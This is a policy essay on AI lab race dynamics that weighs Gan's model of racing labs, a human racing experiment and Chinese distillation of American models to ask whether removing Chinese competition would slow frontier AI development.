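Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ is how strongly a head start affects the contest, and π is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain. With three labs, *r* at 0.0025, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the minimum is about 0.083. Impatience accounts for 0.0025 of this, the shared hazard for 0.005 and the contest for 0.075. Under a common rule the minimum is only *r*, or 0.0025, because when all the labs slow down together, none falls behind the others.

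| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, head start matters half as much | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three labs, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
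| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If we treat a Chinese lab as the fourth competitor, removing it lengthens the takeoff from 14.6 months to 18. A rule shared by the remaining labs then adds another 51 months. On these numbers, removing China has a small direct effect compared with a shared rule. The 3.4-month increase may also be an overestimate, because Gan assumes that every lab has the same computing power, and Chinese labs have much less.

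Gan's model can't prove that American labs would keep racing without China, because he built it on that assumption. He took the 18 months and the 75% risk from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set κ so that three American labs with no foreign rival would choose to spend half their computing power on research. If half the pressure he attributes to domestic competition came from China, removing China would have the same effect as halving κ. The takeoff would then last about 29 months, a substantial slowdown but still far short of 69.

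Removing China could also speed up the domestic race. Cheap Chinese models limit what an American leader can charge, so commercial leadership might be worth more without them. If π in Gan's model rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while κ stays the same, three labs race as fast as the model allows. But a lab without low-priced competitors close behind might not need to release new models as often. We don't know which effect would be larger.

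### One careful lab, and the White House Accord

Gan also finds that if only one of the three labs slows to the pace a common rule would set, its two rivals cut their research from 50% of computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

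He reaches a similar conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord lets each company choose its own speed, so the race doesn't slow down in the model. Its audits could still reduce danger by getting labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the labs didn't respond by spending 75% of their computing power on capability research. With the same safety effort and a common rule, the risk would be about 4%.

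This is a reasonable criticism of the Accord as a way to slow the race. But the model leaves out the effects of oversight. An auditor might find a dangerous flaw and persuade a board to delay a launch. Accidents led OpenAI to delay one this year.

In Gan's model, open source can replace a common rule. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would set if they coordinated. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign labs could also use the findings. Removing China would eliminate most of the foreign use, but labs would still publish late and keep some work private.

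### Where the result fails

Gan calls his numbers illustrative, and his results depend heavily on some of them. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the gap in risk between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The contest also accounts for less of that gap. At 75%, removing the contest before the shared hazard closes 91% of the gap, and removing it afterward closes 39%. At 25%, those figures fall to 69% and 20%.

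If the risk during a full-speed takeoff is below about 12%, the labs would choose to go at least as fast as Gan assumes even without the contest, because of impatience and the shared hazard alone. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%. He thinks the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, which seems right, but not everyone would put it above 12%.

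If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, the calibration also fails because no value of κ makes labs settle on 50%. If safety knowledge doesn't grow with time, waiting only adds danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down.

The common rule is also extreme. Labs would almost stop capability research, spending only 0.06% of computing power on it, and it's hard to imagine Congress or the labs agreeing to that for more than five years. The rule that allows a delay of at most a year is more realistic. It lengthens the takeoff to 30 months and cuts the risk to 47%, which is still much lower than one lab can achieve alone.

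### An experiment with people

Both models assume that labs calculate their interests exactly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead paired 338 people and had them race each other.

In each round, participants chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The more often they chose Unsafe, the greater their risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so participants couldn't plan for the last move.

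The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, which are weaker evidence than a successful prediction. In their two fullest analyses, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were 80 to 90% higher if the opponent had just done so. The effect of position in the race was less clear. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% in one analysis (p = 0.048) and by 21% in the other, where the effect wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.113). But in the estimates for people who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

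The evidence that people copied their opponent is therefore better than the evidence about falling behind, despite the paper's title. If labs behave similarly, one American lab cutting corners could be enough to make another do the same. But the experiment always had two players, so it can't show whether removing a third would help. The participants also weren't running companies, and they risked only their own payoffs.

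### Would China overtake if American labs slowed down?

If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs may slow down too, because they learn so much from American ones. The usual objection to slowing down assumes that Chinese labs would keep going at the same speed. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China about six and a half months behind, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. That advantage should give American labs a bigger lead, so something must be helping China keep up.

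ChinaTalk reports that IFP, an American think tank, estimated how much Chinese labs gain by distilling American models. Based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past, IFP estimated that a 16-fold computing advantage should give American labs a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated, from limited evidence such as experiments with distillation from DeepSeek's R1, that distillation lets Chinese labs recover about 6.5 months, or half of that lead.

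ChinaTalk thinks the total help Chinese labs get from American ones is somewhat larger. It prefers the term "drafting", from the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. Besides distilling American models, Chinese labs can copy efficiency tricks that American labs have shown to work, hear about promising research, and buy training data months later at a much lower price. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

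Distillation has grown. Toner (2026) told the Senate in April that Anthropic had linked DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to more than 24,000 accounts and over 16 million exchanges that it considered distillation attempts. By September, Anthropic had reported that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In that article, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, close to IFP's figure.

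Some researchers think these estimates are too high:

- Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that American outputs give a model a useful start in learning to reason, but denies that distillation is the main driver of Chinese progress.
- Kyle Chan told a House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and that Chinese labs had made genuine innovations.
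- Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the campaigns Anthropic reported probably had very mixed effects.

These objections weaken the 6.5-month figure. IFP's method explains how China can be so close with so little computing power, but efficient designs, skilled researchers and smuggled chips could also be part of the explanation. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs are more efficient overall, since labs with more chips can run more experiments, but it agrees that Chinese labs have made important discoveries, especially about efficiency.

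Even if copying works well, it doesn't follow that Chinese labs could take the lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of a small academic team that had a finished system to aim for and came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because copying Claude could close the gap but would make it difficult to get ahead.

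The size of the gap is also uncertain. In *China is having another AI moment*, Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Both figures measure how long ago American labs reached the level Chinese labs have now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this lag from the time Chinese labs will need to reach today's frontier. That time matters more if American labs slow down, and it is harder to estimate because Chinese labs would have fewer new models to learn from.

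### Slower research and later releases

According to ChinaTalk, limiting the labs' computing power or their use of AI to automate research would shrink the US lead, though perhaps by less than people expect, and probably wouldn't eliminate it. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if it's worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. Halving US computing power would therefore take about three months off a lead of six or seven, and a second halving would remove most of what remained.

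Holding finished models back for longer testing may not shrink the American lead. If Chinese labs gain six months by following American ones, and American labs wait an extra six months before each release, the work Chinese labs can copy will be six months older. The real gap might stay the same or even grow.

If ChinaTalk is right, the argument that China would overtake the US is weakest as an objection to giving testers more time and stronger as an objection to limits on research. A lab that waited could still lose customers, but some of them would go to an American competitor or keep using an older model.

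American labs are trying to stop distillation, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the amount of data copiers collect by 90 to 99%. If that lasts, delaying a release would deprive Chinese labs of less, because they would already be learning less from released models. But they would probably also be further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports estimates that the gap could grow to nine months, from three to six, partly because of tighter rules on renting chips abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* says that completely cutting off China's access to American chips, models and chipmaking tools could make the lead last years.

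These measures are a partial test of what American labs would do without China. If Chinese competition sets their pace, they should launch models less often as their lead grows. It's too early to say whether that is happening, and the accidents of 2026 gave labs another reason to slow down.

### What would change in Washington

The best argument that removing China would matter is political. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead at only six to nine months. He has concluded that "every month counts", and when Moonshot released Kimi K3 he argued that the United States couldn't risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. He couldn't use that argument against regulation if there were no Chinese labs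 to compete with.

The government would also have less reason to speed the labs up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. They warn that racing could lead the US and China to weaken safety practices and regulation, and say that China doesn't yet seem set on racing to superintelligence.

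Labs would also find it easier to support a common rule. With no Chinese lab to catch up, Amodei's limit on how far US labs could slow down would disappear, and supporters of pacing could ask for a slowdown of years instead of months. In Gan's model, the common rule slows the labs most.

But Congress would still have to pass the rule, and many objections to it have nothing to do with China, so they would apply even if Chinese labs closed. Critics say regulation would protect rich companies from new competitors. Meta's allies dislike having different laws in different states, and companies don't want to give up income. Trump said in September that a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI.

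Opponents of AI safety bills have also cited China against rules that would hardly slow the labs down. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, American safety bills would require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they could. None of these duties limits how fast the labs can develop AI, and the article calls them relatively cheap. If so, fear of losing to China can't fully explain the opposition.

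A large American lead may not be enough to get AI regulation passed. Opponents of California's SB 1047 cited China, and the governor vetoed the bill only four months after the Chinese lag had peaked. The veto is a reason to doubt Anthropic's hope that a longer lead would make governments more willing to regulate. But it is one decision about one bill, and if there were no Chinese labs at all, opponents couldn't cite even a distant rival.

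Antitrust law could become a bigger obstacle to a joint slowdown. Gan suggests that regulators could treat agreements on research pace and safety differently from agreements on prices or output, but he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. If the main American labs agreed to slow down today, customers could still turn to a Chinese model. Without Chinese models, the same agreement would cover almost every leading lab in the world, and a court would have more reason to worry about higher prices and less choice. The labs would then have a greater need for an exemption, though Congress might also be more willing to grant one because nobody could argue that it would help China.

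Modest safety laws would probably pass sooner without competition from China. A limit on how fast labs develop AI would have a better chance than it has now, but companies that profit from being first would still oppose it. Until such a limit passed, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be only weeks apart, and each would have nearly as much reason as before to launch first.
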